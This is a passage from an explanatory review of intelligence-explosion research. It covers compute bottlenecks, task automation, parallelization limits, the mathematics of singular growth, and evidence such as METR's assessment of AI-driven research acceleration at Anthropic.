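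The result depended entirely on how they described an experiment. When they compared the amount of compute with the number of staff, the elasticity of substitution was 2.58. An elasticity above 1 means the inputs are substitutes, so the usual condition for an explosion applies, that r exceeds 1.

Whitfill and Wu then assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the best current models, so each experiment needs more compute as those models grow. Under this assumption, they estimated an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. If the elasticity is below 1 and compute is fixed, an explosion requires ideas to get easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible,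 because a fixed team of humans could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

It is hard to choose between the two results. The version with the simpler measure of compute has better data, but if it were correct, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely. The version with large experiments has a serious problem because Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This implies that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of the two inputs whose effect they wanted to measure.

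Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which extra researchers always help but help less when compute stays fixed. Since compute receives about two-thirds of the weight, r falls to about a third of its original value, which puts all of their central estimates below 1.

Even if compute eventually stops the acceleration, it might not do so soon. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* takes a common economic formula in which labour and compute are mild complements and supposes that a company gains an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers. Software progress would then be at most about 30 times as fast as it is now, but a year at that speed would still bring about 30 years of progress at today's pace. In an earlier blog post, which Forethought quotes, Epoch AI had argued that the amount software could improve before a shortage of compute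 ended the acceleration depends heavily on how strongly experiments and insight complement each other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of that.

Eth and Davidson answer the compute objection by arguing that better algorithms reduce the compute experiments need, as they have in the past. This doesn't help in Whitfill and Wu's version with large experiments, because the same algorithms also allow a better leading model to be trained, and researchers then want to experiment at that new level. Learning from small experiments is more promising. A company that can predict full-size results from experiments a thousandth of the size can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-size experiment. But a fixed advantage like this doesn't change the condition for an explosion, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at such predictions.

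Ho and Whitfill suggest testing this by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they improve the software. They also want to know how much past progress came from better data, since a feedback loop that needs fresh data from outside could stall too. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will no longer supply new data fast enough to sustain even the present pace. Models can make up for the shortage in mathematics and coding by learning from their own attempts, but biology may still require slow, expensive laboratory work.

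### When chips improve too

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, as the definition of a software intelligence explosion requires. But AI could also design better chips and help to build more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields in which progress in one raises the productivity of the others, as better chips help software research. It also includes an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes super-exponential, meaning its percentage rate keeps rising, if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single field could do so alone.

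In their simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces singular growth within six years. They describe the simulation as simple, so the six-year timeline deserves less confidence than the general point that acceleration can continue with a software r somewhat below 1 if automation extends to other sectors.

Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds, based on judgement, that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself: about 50% for software, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The software loop is the quickest of the three, although it has the lowest odds.

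### Tasks that AI can't do

Setting E proportional to A assumes that AI can do every part of the research. Tadepalli drops this assumption and divides research into many tasks, some of which only people can do. AI can then improve in *capability*, the share of tasks it can do, and in *efficiency*, the work it gets from each unit of compute on those tasks.

Tadepalli separates them because the standard model lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible.

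Tadepalli proves that if the numbers of chips and people stay fixed, a software intelligence explosion requires both capability and efficiency to improve fast enough. Each has its own version of r, and the smaller value determines the long-run pace and must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur.

If AI quickly becomes more efficient but is slow to learn new tasks, the tasks left to people limit the pace of research. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. If extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another, unlimited AI labour makes research ten times as productive as it would be with people alone, because everyone can concentrate on the remaining 10%. This is the same limit as in Thorstad's example of the program with one slow part. If extra work on one task can partly make up for too little on another, the limit is higher. It is 100 times when the elasticity of substitution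 between tasks is 0.5. In both cases the limit rises only when AI learns to do more of the tasks.

If only capability improves quickly, AI can do more and more kinds of work, but the company's chips still supply a limited amount of AI labour, which is spread over more tasks. The workforce can never exceed the people plus the AI researchers that the chips can run. Because ideas keep getting harder to find, a workforce of limited size makes slower and slower progress.

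In Tadepalli's model, AI's share of research approaches 100% but never reaches it, and an explosion can still happen if the human share shrinks fast enough. Pointing to a few tasks that AI can't yet do is therefore a weak argument against an explosion. Davidson and colleagues likewise find that such bottlenecks don't overturn their result if automation advances quickly enough. Tadepalli's figures suggest that efficiency is more likely than capability to be the limit.

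Tadepalli's proof counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could still stop an explosion even when both conditions hold. The proof also still assumes that quantity can replace quality within a single task, which is more plausible for one task than for AI research as a whole.

### Work that has to happen in order

Jones's equation allows for researchers getting in each other's way, but only mildly. With a λ of 0.5, a company that employs a hundred times as many researchers still makes progress ten times as fast, and one that employs a million times as many makes progress a thousand times as fast. Ho and Whitfill object that nobody could get unlimited software progress in five minutes, even with infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford. Economists have checked the equation against workforces that grew by a few per cent a year, but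 not against ones that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years.

*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) illustrates the problem with a factory that makes robots. However many engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. With a good enough simulator of the production line, they could run many tests at once, but someone has to build the simulator first.

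Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". At any given time, they limit how many researchers can usefully work in parallel. In AI research, part of the limit comes from experiments whose computations have steps that must run in order. More chips allow more experiments side by side but don't make any one of them finish sooner. The rest comes from coordination, since a million AI researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. Anthropic's work on teams of AI agents is one attempt to raise the limit.

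What happens to an explosion then depends on how fast the limit rises:

- If it rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, the standard condition on r still holds.
- If it rises faster than technology in general but more slowly than the workforce, an explosion still happens, but it takes longer.
- If it rises only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it climb indefinitely.

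This weakens the evidence for an explosion more than the evidence against one. If r is below 1, the loop still can't accelerate on fixed inputs, but if r is above 1, it may or may not accelerate, and we can't tell which from historical estimates of r.

AI researchers do have some advantages over people here. New copies start with all the others' knowledge, and they can share code and experimental records without years of training. Trammell expects this to produce a large but finite one-off gain in how many can work together. Today's copies also reason too much alike. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein, though developers may eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

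Trammell still thinks that automating research will probably lead to a technological explosion, partly because AI researchers may improve in judgement as well as in number. To find out how much the limit matters, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for the same length of time, such as making the small language model NanoGPT cheaper to train. At some group size, extra agents would mostly repeat each other's work. Researchers could then give the agents better tools for coordination and measure how much that size changes.

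## Does the hypothesis need infinite growth, or only a period of fast growth?

In the standard growth model, AI progress that keeps speeding up becomes infinite in a finite time. In the worked example from Chan and colleagues, software quality first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. These times (4.5 + 3.4 + 2.6 months and so on) add up to about 19 months, so if the pattern held, software quality would double infinitely many times within that period.

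Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, works through the mathematics in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) and doubts that anyone in the field expects growth to become infinite. Modellers normally assume that the equation will stop fitting before the date when it reaches infinity, just as an exponential curve fits a population's early growth but fails once the population gets crowded. The equation is still useful if it fits better than the alternatives for a while.

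### How an equation reaches infinity

The simplest version of the feedback makes the speed of improvement depend on a power of capability:

*rate of improvement = k × A^p*

A is AI capability and k is a constant. The exponent p is above 1 exactly when the returns to research effort, r, are above 1. If p is 1, growth is exponential.

Suppose that p is 2, A starts at 1, and k is 1 per year. A then climbs from 1 to 2 in six months, from 2 to 4 in three months, and from 4 to 8 in six weeks. Each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many fit into one year, and A reaches infinity at the end of it. Lowering the exponent postpones this singularity, but doesn't remove it unless p falls to 1. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 2003) that A reaches infinity after 10 years with an exponent of 1.1 and after 100 years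 with an exponent of 1.01.

Moravec had earlier tried to remove the infinity by weakening his assumptions. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), computers produce knowledge, and knowledge makes computers faster. He first assumed that each new piece of knowledge multiplies computing speed, then decided this was too optimistic because new discoveries often make old ones obsolete. He then assumed that the power of each computer and the number of computers both grow in proportion to knowledge. Total computing power then grows as the square of knowledge, and knowledge still becomes infinite at a finite date. Growth becomes exponential only when total computing power rises in proportion to knowledge.

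To find out what produces the infinity, Ord replaces the power of A with an arbitrary function, f(A), that always stays positive. The time needed for a small gain in capability is the size of the gain divided by the speed of improvement at that level. Adding up these times for every level above the starting point gives:

*time to reach infinity = ∫ dA ÷ f(A)*

If this total is finite, growth is singular. If the total has no upper limit, A never becomes infinite, however fast it grows.

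Ord's main example of very fast growth that never becomes infinite is f(A) = A × log(A). The percentage growth rate is log(A), which rises as A rises, so growth is super-exponential. Successive doublings take times roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of these times grows without limit, so A is still finite after any number of years. If A starts at 10 and the unit of time is a year, A is about 500 after one year, 25 million after two and 10²⁰ after three.

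Growth of this kind could arise if A is the number of AI researchers and each researcher becomes slightly more productive as A grows, in proportion to its logarithm. Moravec had found much the same boundary, and that squaring the logarithm makes growth infinite in finite time again. For continuous equations like these, the gap between exponential and singular growth is therefore very narrow, and a small increase in the difficulty of research could move a process out of that gap.

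Kurzweil preferred the version without an infinity. According to Ord, he argued in a 2003 exchange with Vinge and Moravec that A × log(A) was more plausible than a higher power of A, because it is hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. Two years later, in the epilogue to *The Singularity Is Near*, he did compare his Singularity with the mathematical kind. He wrote that if a future civilisation could create and colonise other universes, its intelligence could ultimately exceed any specific finite level. But exponential growth that never stops also exceeds every finite level, whereas a mathematical singularity does so by a fixed date, which is a much stronger claim. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out that people now commonly use "Singularity" for the outcome of very rapid AI progress, even when nothing in their model becomes infinite.

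### A trip round the loop takes time

All these equations assume that an improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a company has to train, test and install a better system before that system can do any research. The time from one improvement to the next is called the generation time. Ord's examples range from seconds for redesigning the software tools around a model, to months for improving the main training run, to decades for replacing the machines that print today's most advanced chips.

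If the generation time is fixed, singular growth is impossible. Suppose that A starts at 2 and the rate of improvement is A² per year. In the continuous equation, A becomes infinite after six months. If each trip round the loop takes a year and adds A², A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after four years. This growth is extraordinarily fast, but a finite number of trips, each adding a finite amount, can't produce an infinite total.

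Ord proves that growth in discrete steps is singular only if two conditions both hold:

- The generation times shrink fast enough that infinitely many trips fit into a finite period.
- A eventually passes every finite level as the trips continue.

Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. Suppose the trips take 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month and so on, and each trip multiplies A by 2^A. The gains are enormous, but the total time has no upper limit, so A is finite at every date. Now suppose that trip number n takes 1/n^1.01 months, which is barely faster, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains keep shrinking, yet A becomes infinite after a little over eight years.

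Singular growth therefore depends mainly on how fast the loop shortens, and hardly at all on how much each pass achieves. Better AI doesn't automatically shorten the loop. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap for recursive self-improvement, notes that a larger gain in one generation doesn't necessarily make the next one arrive sooner.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

The argument from speed alone goes back to the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. In Ord's simplified version, successive doublings take 24, 12, 6, 3 months and so on, and the number of doublings reaches infinity at month 48.

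Suppose instead that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory can't build new chips any faster. The first five doublings still finish at months 24, 36, 42, 45 and 46.5. The sixth would have taken about three weeks but now takes a month, so it finishes at month 47.5, and the seventh finishes at month 48.5. At month 48, when speed would have become infinite without the limit, it is only 64 times what it was at the start. From then on it doubles every month, which is exponential growth. This is still fast, multiplying speed by 4,096 each year, but speed never becomes infinite.

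Solomonoff's model was more gradual. In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), he assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, that the speed of this decline was proportional to the number of computer scientists, human and artificial, and that society spent a fixed amount each year on artificial ones. Total research capacity becomes infinite after about 11 years if a year's spending initially buys a tenth as much capacity as the whole human community has, and after a little over 21 years if it buys a hundredth as much.

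Solomonoff called this date the "infinity point" but did not believe in it. He wrote that when infinities like this occur in science, they usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing would keep getting cheaper, because past price drops had depended on radically new technologies such as transistors and integrated circuits. He instead forecast that the community would become at least 100 times as large during those 11 years. In his equations, it reaches that size about six weeks before the infinity point, so his forecast would hold even if the equations failed throughout the last month.

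Some loops in AI research are already very short, but Ord doubts that they could drive unlimited improvement. An AI agent can redesign its own tools in seconds. If its underlying model never changes, though, the agent will probably run out of useful redesigns quite soon. A company also can't skip the longer loops by trying every possible model at once. Trammell calculates that a model with 10 trillion adjustable numbers, each either 0 or 1, would have 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, far too many to store.

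### A region with two edges

Generation time affects how fast an acceleration can go. Whether progress accelerates at all depends on a contest between feedback and rising difficulty, and the balance can change as AI improves. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, describes this with a reproduction number, much as epidemiologists describe an outbreak by the number of people each patient infects:

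*reproduction number = realised feedback ÷ hardness*

Feedback is how much a small gain in AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research. Feedback is "realised" only if the gain survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system. Hardness is how much the same gain lowers productivity by using up the easier ideas. If an improvement raises later productivity by 3% through feedback and lowers it by 2% through hardness, the reproduction number is 3 ÷ 2, or 1.5, and its effect grows from one development cycle to the next. If the number is below 1, the effect fades.

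An invented example shows how AI could enter a self-amplifying region and then leave it. Capability, x, runs from 0 today to 1 at the limit of current methods. Hardness is 2/(1 − x), the formula in Burtsev's scenarios, so research gets harder without bound as capability nears the limit. Feedback is 10x, a formula made up for this example.

| Capability (x) | Feedback | Hardness | Reproduction number |
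|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 2.2 | 0.45 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 1.25 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 20 | 0.45 |

Feedback exceeds hardness only when x is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, AI contributes too little to research. Above it, AI contributes still more, but the remaining ideas are too hard to find. Nothing becomes infinite within the range. Burtsev adds that a scientific breakthrough could raise the limit and start another period of self-amplification, so progress might come in several bursts.

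Progress can be fast outside the region. In Burtsev's basic model, extra staff and computing power speed up the feedback and the exhaustion of ideas equally. If a company at x = 0.2 hires people and buys chips until its research is ten times as productive, it will progress ten times as fast, but its reproduction number will still be 0.8.

Progress can also be slow inside it. At x = 0.3 the reproduction number is 1.05, so the effect of an improvement grows by at most 5% with each development cycle. If a cycle takes six months, that is at most about 10% a year, which would be hard to notice. Spending more on research can't raise this yearly limit unless it also shortens the cycle.

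In Burtsev's scenarios, feedback can speed up AI progress even if it never amplifies itself. He put general human-level AI at x = 0.5 and superintelligence at x = 0.8, and set the pace so that they would arrive after 24 and 96 years without feedback. Weak feedback, with a reproduction number that stayed below 1, brought superintelligence forward by 22 years. The strongest feedback he tried cut the gap between human-level AI and superintelligence from 72 years to less than six months. These scenarios are not forecasts, because Burtsev chose the values to produce different kinds of behaviour, and nobody has measured how strong the feedback is or how quickly research is getting harder.

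He also found that a group of laboratories could be self-amplifying even if none of its members were. Suppose that an improvement at either of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.7 within that laboratory and 0.4 at the other, which copies it. Each laboratory's own reproduction number is below 1, but the pair's is 1.1, so a company that studied only its own research could miss the self-amplification.

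### Ceilings and phases

Improvement could stop at many levels. Ord points out that even a perfect reasoner would need experiments to learn about the world and could still lose a game from a hopeless position. It would also have limited resources, because the solar system has only one star and expansion beyond it would be slow. But an explosion might end long before AI became a perfect reasoner. The limits of silicon chips may be far below those set by the laws of physics, neural networks may not be the best design, and training data may lack the information needed for some skills. Improvement might also stall because of a weakness in the system that started it.

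An intelligence explosion might not produce an all-knowing machine, and different explosions might end at different levels. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord compared a superintelligence developed inside a data centre to a brilliant new graduate. It might be the best applicant for any entry-level job but lack the experience to run a large company. He guessed that it could need six months to 20 years to reach senior level, depending on the job.

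If the generation time has a minimum and intelligence has a ceiling, Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly go through several phases:

1. People do the research, and AI capability grows exponentially.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the loop gets shorter, so the percentage growth rate climbs. Growth is super-exponential.
3. The loop can't get any shorter. Growth is exponential again, but much faster than before.
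4. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

This assumes that each pass through the loop improves AI by the same percentage. If each pass instead added the same fixed amount, growth in the third phase would be linear. Either way, many years of progress could happen in a short time during the middle phases, which is all that Chan and colleagues' definition of an intelligence explosion requires.

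In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) estimated how much progress there might be before software reached its limits. They guessed that a software intelligence explosion would probably compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but was somewhat unlikely to compress more than ten years into one.

The estimate is weakest on where the limits lie. The researchers asked various people how much more efficient software could become than the human brain, then had others review the answers. One of the researchers later agreed with a critic that the true uncertainty was much wider than the range in their simulations, and that a wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. A wider range should also allow for limits that are closer than they assumed. The estimate is therefore better evidence that a large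 but finite burst is possible than of how large it would be.

### Infinities that don't matter

Some measures of AI could become infinite without anything remarkable happening. Ord's example is the average time a machine runs between mistakes. A system that gets 99% of its tasks right makes a mistake about once in every 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right about once in every 1,000. If accuracy then rises from 99.9% to 100%, a gain of only 0.1 percentage points, the average time between mistakes becomes infinite. Similarly, Hutter's chess score can either level off or grow to infinity, depending on how one expresses it.

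Physicists have met the same problem. Karl Schwarzschild's description of a black hole, published in 1916, contained a singularity at the event horizon, the boundary from which light can't escape. Decades later, physicists established that this singularity came only from the choice of coordinates, and that changing the coordinates removed it but not the singularity at the centre of the black hole.

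One popular measure of AI progress may have this problem. The research group METR estimates a "time horizon" for each AI system, based on how long people take to do the tasks it can complete reliably. Ord argues that an infinite time horizon would mean only that the system never failed at tasks of the kind METR tests. It might still be poor at learning from experience or having original ideas.

Efficiency could be misleading in a similar way. Much recent progress has come from training models on problems whose answers a computer can check. Even unlimited computing power might not make a model trained this way good at work where there is no clear way to check the answer.

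Changing the scale doesn't always remove an infinity. If A becomes infinite on some date, its logarithm becomes infinite on the same date. Researchers who disagree about whether to use A or its logarithm may therefore disagree about whether growth is exponential, but they have to agree about whether it is singular. The infinity disappears only if they replace A with a measure that has a maximum, such as a percentage score.

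### What measurements can settle

Suppose a measure of AI capability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly rate kept rising by ten percentage points, it would be 120% in the twelfth month. Capability would be about 310 times its original level after a year, but it would still be finite in every later month. Anyone who fitted the power equation to the first three months would instead predict that capability would become infinite.

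Ord concludes from this that no measurement over a limited range can settle whether growth is singular, because that depends on what happens at every level of capability, however high. A process that accelerates now may fade later, and one that is fading may recover. This also limits what can be inferred from the estimates of r, which describe software improvement over a few past years. Ord still counts an r above 1 as evidence for an explosion and an r below 1 as evidence against it, but thinks researchers should also ask how r is changing and how short the generation time could become. He suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times.

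Small errors matter a great deal near the threshold, and two of the three intervals Ho and Whitfill estimated for r include it.

These problems are much less serious for the claim that several years of progress will happen within months. Researchers could check this claim by comparing the new pace with the old one, without knowing what would happen at higher levels of capability.

A speed-up could be dangerous even if it didn't keep accelerating. Ord imagines that AI makes research ten times as fast but the growth curve otherwise keeps its shape. Each year would then bring a decade of progress at today's pace, and a company three months behind its rival would be behind by two and a half years of such progress. Each new model could be a much bigger jump than the last, leaving society less chance to learn from the problems of weaker systems, and safety research might not speed up to match.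 In the interview with Wiblin, Ord said that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he still considers the possible speed-up one of the biggest issues in AI.

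## How strong is the feedback in AI laboratories now?

AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of their own work AI does. Chan and colleagues cite two from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and over 80% in May 2026. The share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

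OpenAI published its own account, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, in September 2026. Chan and colleagues count it among the companies' voluntary reports, whose coverage they call incomplete and uneven. OpenAI has said that practically every part of the company uses AI, and that systems that write and run code help train, evaluate and secure its future models. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Outsiders don't know the starting share, so coding models may still use only a small part of the total.

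### Why a share of the work is not a speed-up

Suppose AI takes over 26% of a team's work and does it instantly. The team still has to do the other 74%, so it finishes about 1.35 times as fast. If writing code is half the job and AI writes 80% of the code instantly, the team is about 1.7 times as fast. The real gain from handing over work is smaller, because people have to explain the task and check the result. But AI may help people with the work they keep.

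In a study of its own staff, Anthropic found that 27% of the work they did with Claude was on tasks that nobody would otherwise have done, such as building interactive dashboards. Such tasks may be useful, but they don't save time on existing work.

Counting code has the same problem. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, which measures time horizons, argued that this did not amount to eight times as much research. Readers of his post discussed a simple case in which engineers spend half their time coding and extra code can't replace their other work. Even if coding took no time, their useful output could only double. An eightfold rise in code therefore suggests that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Engineers might test many more ideas but find good ones about as often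 as before. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

Companies can instead ask staff how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues list reported speedups of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers, and about 4 times at Anthropic with Claude Mythos Preview, a model from 2026. But people are poor judges of this. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the staff survey in it provided little evidence, partly because the sample was small and partly because earlier research had shown that accurate answers to such questions are hard to get.

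Experiments don't rely on people's impressions, but they are hard to keep up to date. In early 2025, METR found that software developers took 19% longer on tasks when they used AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. A year later, METR (2026) thought AI probably sped developers up, but its new experiment gave only very weak evidence of how much. METR had cut participants' pay from $150 an hour to $50, which affected who took part, and it couldn't reliably time developers who ran several AI agents at once.

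Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would not give the pace of AI progress, because progress also depends on compute. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and guesses that the pace would double if staff worked about five times as fast.

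### What tests of AI systems measure

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The Decoder reports horizons of four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon used to double about every seven months and now doubles about every four.

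*METR Time Horizons* estimates that horizons grew about threefold a year before 2024 and have since grown about tenfold a year, doubling roughly every three and a half months. It predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027. Much of the recent gain came from reinforcement learning, and companies can't keep increasing their spending on it so quickly once it takes up a sizeable part of their compute.

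METR's time-horizon measure is also running out of tasks hard enough to test the newest models. METR put the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, near the upper end of what it could measure. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure.

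A shorter doubling time shows that AI is improving faster, but not that AI is causing the speedup. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the same point about public tests in general, and argues that only evidence from inside AI companies can show how much AI speeds up its own development.

Tests also tend to overstate how useful a model is. In SWE-bench, a widely used test, models try to fix real problems in open-source software, and automated checks assess the results. *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (Whitfill, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a METR study, found that many AI-written pull requests (PRs), or proposed changes to a program, passed the checks but were not good enough for the projects to accept.

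Research ability is uneven too. Cunningham and colleagues report that models generally beat people at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the people have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complex debugging. According to Chan and colleagues, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that take experienced researchers hours or days.

The evidence on whether AI can choose which research ideas to pursue is mixed, as it is for coding. Chan and colleagues note that AI systems sometimes predict more accurately than human experts which ideas will succeed. Cunningham and colleagues cite Si and colleagues (2025), who found that AI-generated research ideas were rated highly compared with human ones, and Trehan and Chopra (2026), who found weaknesses in both AI's research judgement and its execution. Better choices would ease a shortage of compute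 for experiments, because a laboratory could learn more from the same chips.

In a related test, Anthropic picked difficult moments from real research sessions and compared Claude's choice of the next step with the human researcher's. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* gives Claude's score as 51% in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Because all the moments were difficult, the score is weak evidence of how well Claude makes ordinary decisions.

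### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on the pace of progress comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Between August and October, METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's data on test scores, compute, staffing and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises METR's findings. METR relied mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests into one score. The scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier pace, the last year's progress would have taken about two years.

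Other ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR said the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures are too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration, which would mean that AI by itself made progress about 1.7 times as fast. The writer Benjamin Todd had warned in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the leap to Claude Mythos might instead have come from an unusually large increase in training compute, which Anthropic couldn't sustain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration it measured. Its result also fits Redwood Research's conversion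 better than Anthropic's, which would require staff to be around forty times as productive.

Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic, which had the right to redact the report, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Anthropic's public statements had also left out some detail. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

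Progress can double in speed without much help from AI. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. At the time, AI wrote hardly any of the code at Anthropic. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with heavier use of reinforcement learning. METR's comparison period began in March 2024, so the new acceleration is in addition to nearly all of the earlier one. But the earlier acceleration shows that one good training method can produce a jump of this size.

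Even if AI did cause a speed-up, progress might then continue at the new pace without accelerating further. METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model, although researchers described early signs that it soon might. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

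### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham and colleagues compare the available data with the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. In their model, AI progress meets the condition if this product is above 1:

*return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better software*

They set the return to research at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling each year. They use 6.5 for the last term, which means that doubling software efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The middle term therefore has to be at least 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra point on the index has to make AI research at least 15% more productive.

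Since the return to research is 1, each doubling of software efficiency has to double research effort for progress to keep its pace. A doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 points, so each point has to raise research effort by a little over 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate from engineers' reports of how much AI helps them that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. At that rate, 4.5 points raise research effort by only about half. The product is then about 0.6, so progress would slow down if companies stopped adding people and chips.

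Both numbers are rough. The 9% depends on the same kind of reports that METR distrusts, and Cunningham and colleagues say it has been rising. The 15% depends on how fast software improves, which they assumed was threefold a year, though they cite one estimate of tenfold. If that estimate is right and research effort has only tripled each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the loop already sustains itself. If research effort has instead been growing fivefold a year, perhaps because companies now run so many coding models, the threshold rises to about 23%.

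Tadepalli uses trends in AI progress rather than staff reports. In Tadepalli's model, an intelligence explosion requires returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability.

- *Efficiency returns* compare how fast the compute needed for a fixed set of tasks has fallen with how fast research inputs have grown. The estimate is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.
- *Capability returns* compare how fast AI has taken over new tasks with the same growth in inputs. The estimate is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

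Tadepalli estimates capability by combining the growth of METR's time horizon with data on how long research tasks take people. Tadepalli assumes that tasks become rarer at a regular rate as they get longer, so each doubling of the horizon removes the same fraction of the tasks that only people can still do. If AI improves more slowly at messy research projects than at METR's tasks, the true capability returns are lower than 3.45.

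Tadepalli then ran a simulation that repeatedly drew a value for each uncertain quantity from its plausible range. An explosion occurred in 49% of the draws. Efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80% of draws, so they usually decided the outcome. An explosion occurred in 85% of the fifth of draws with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest. Published estimates of the rate of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten. Knowing that rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing everything else in the model would remove 24%.

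The model behind the 49% assumes that past trends continue and leaves out the compute that experiments need, so the figure is not the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. It could also understate the chance of a short burst of progress, because the model counts only lasting acceleration.

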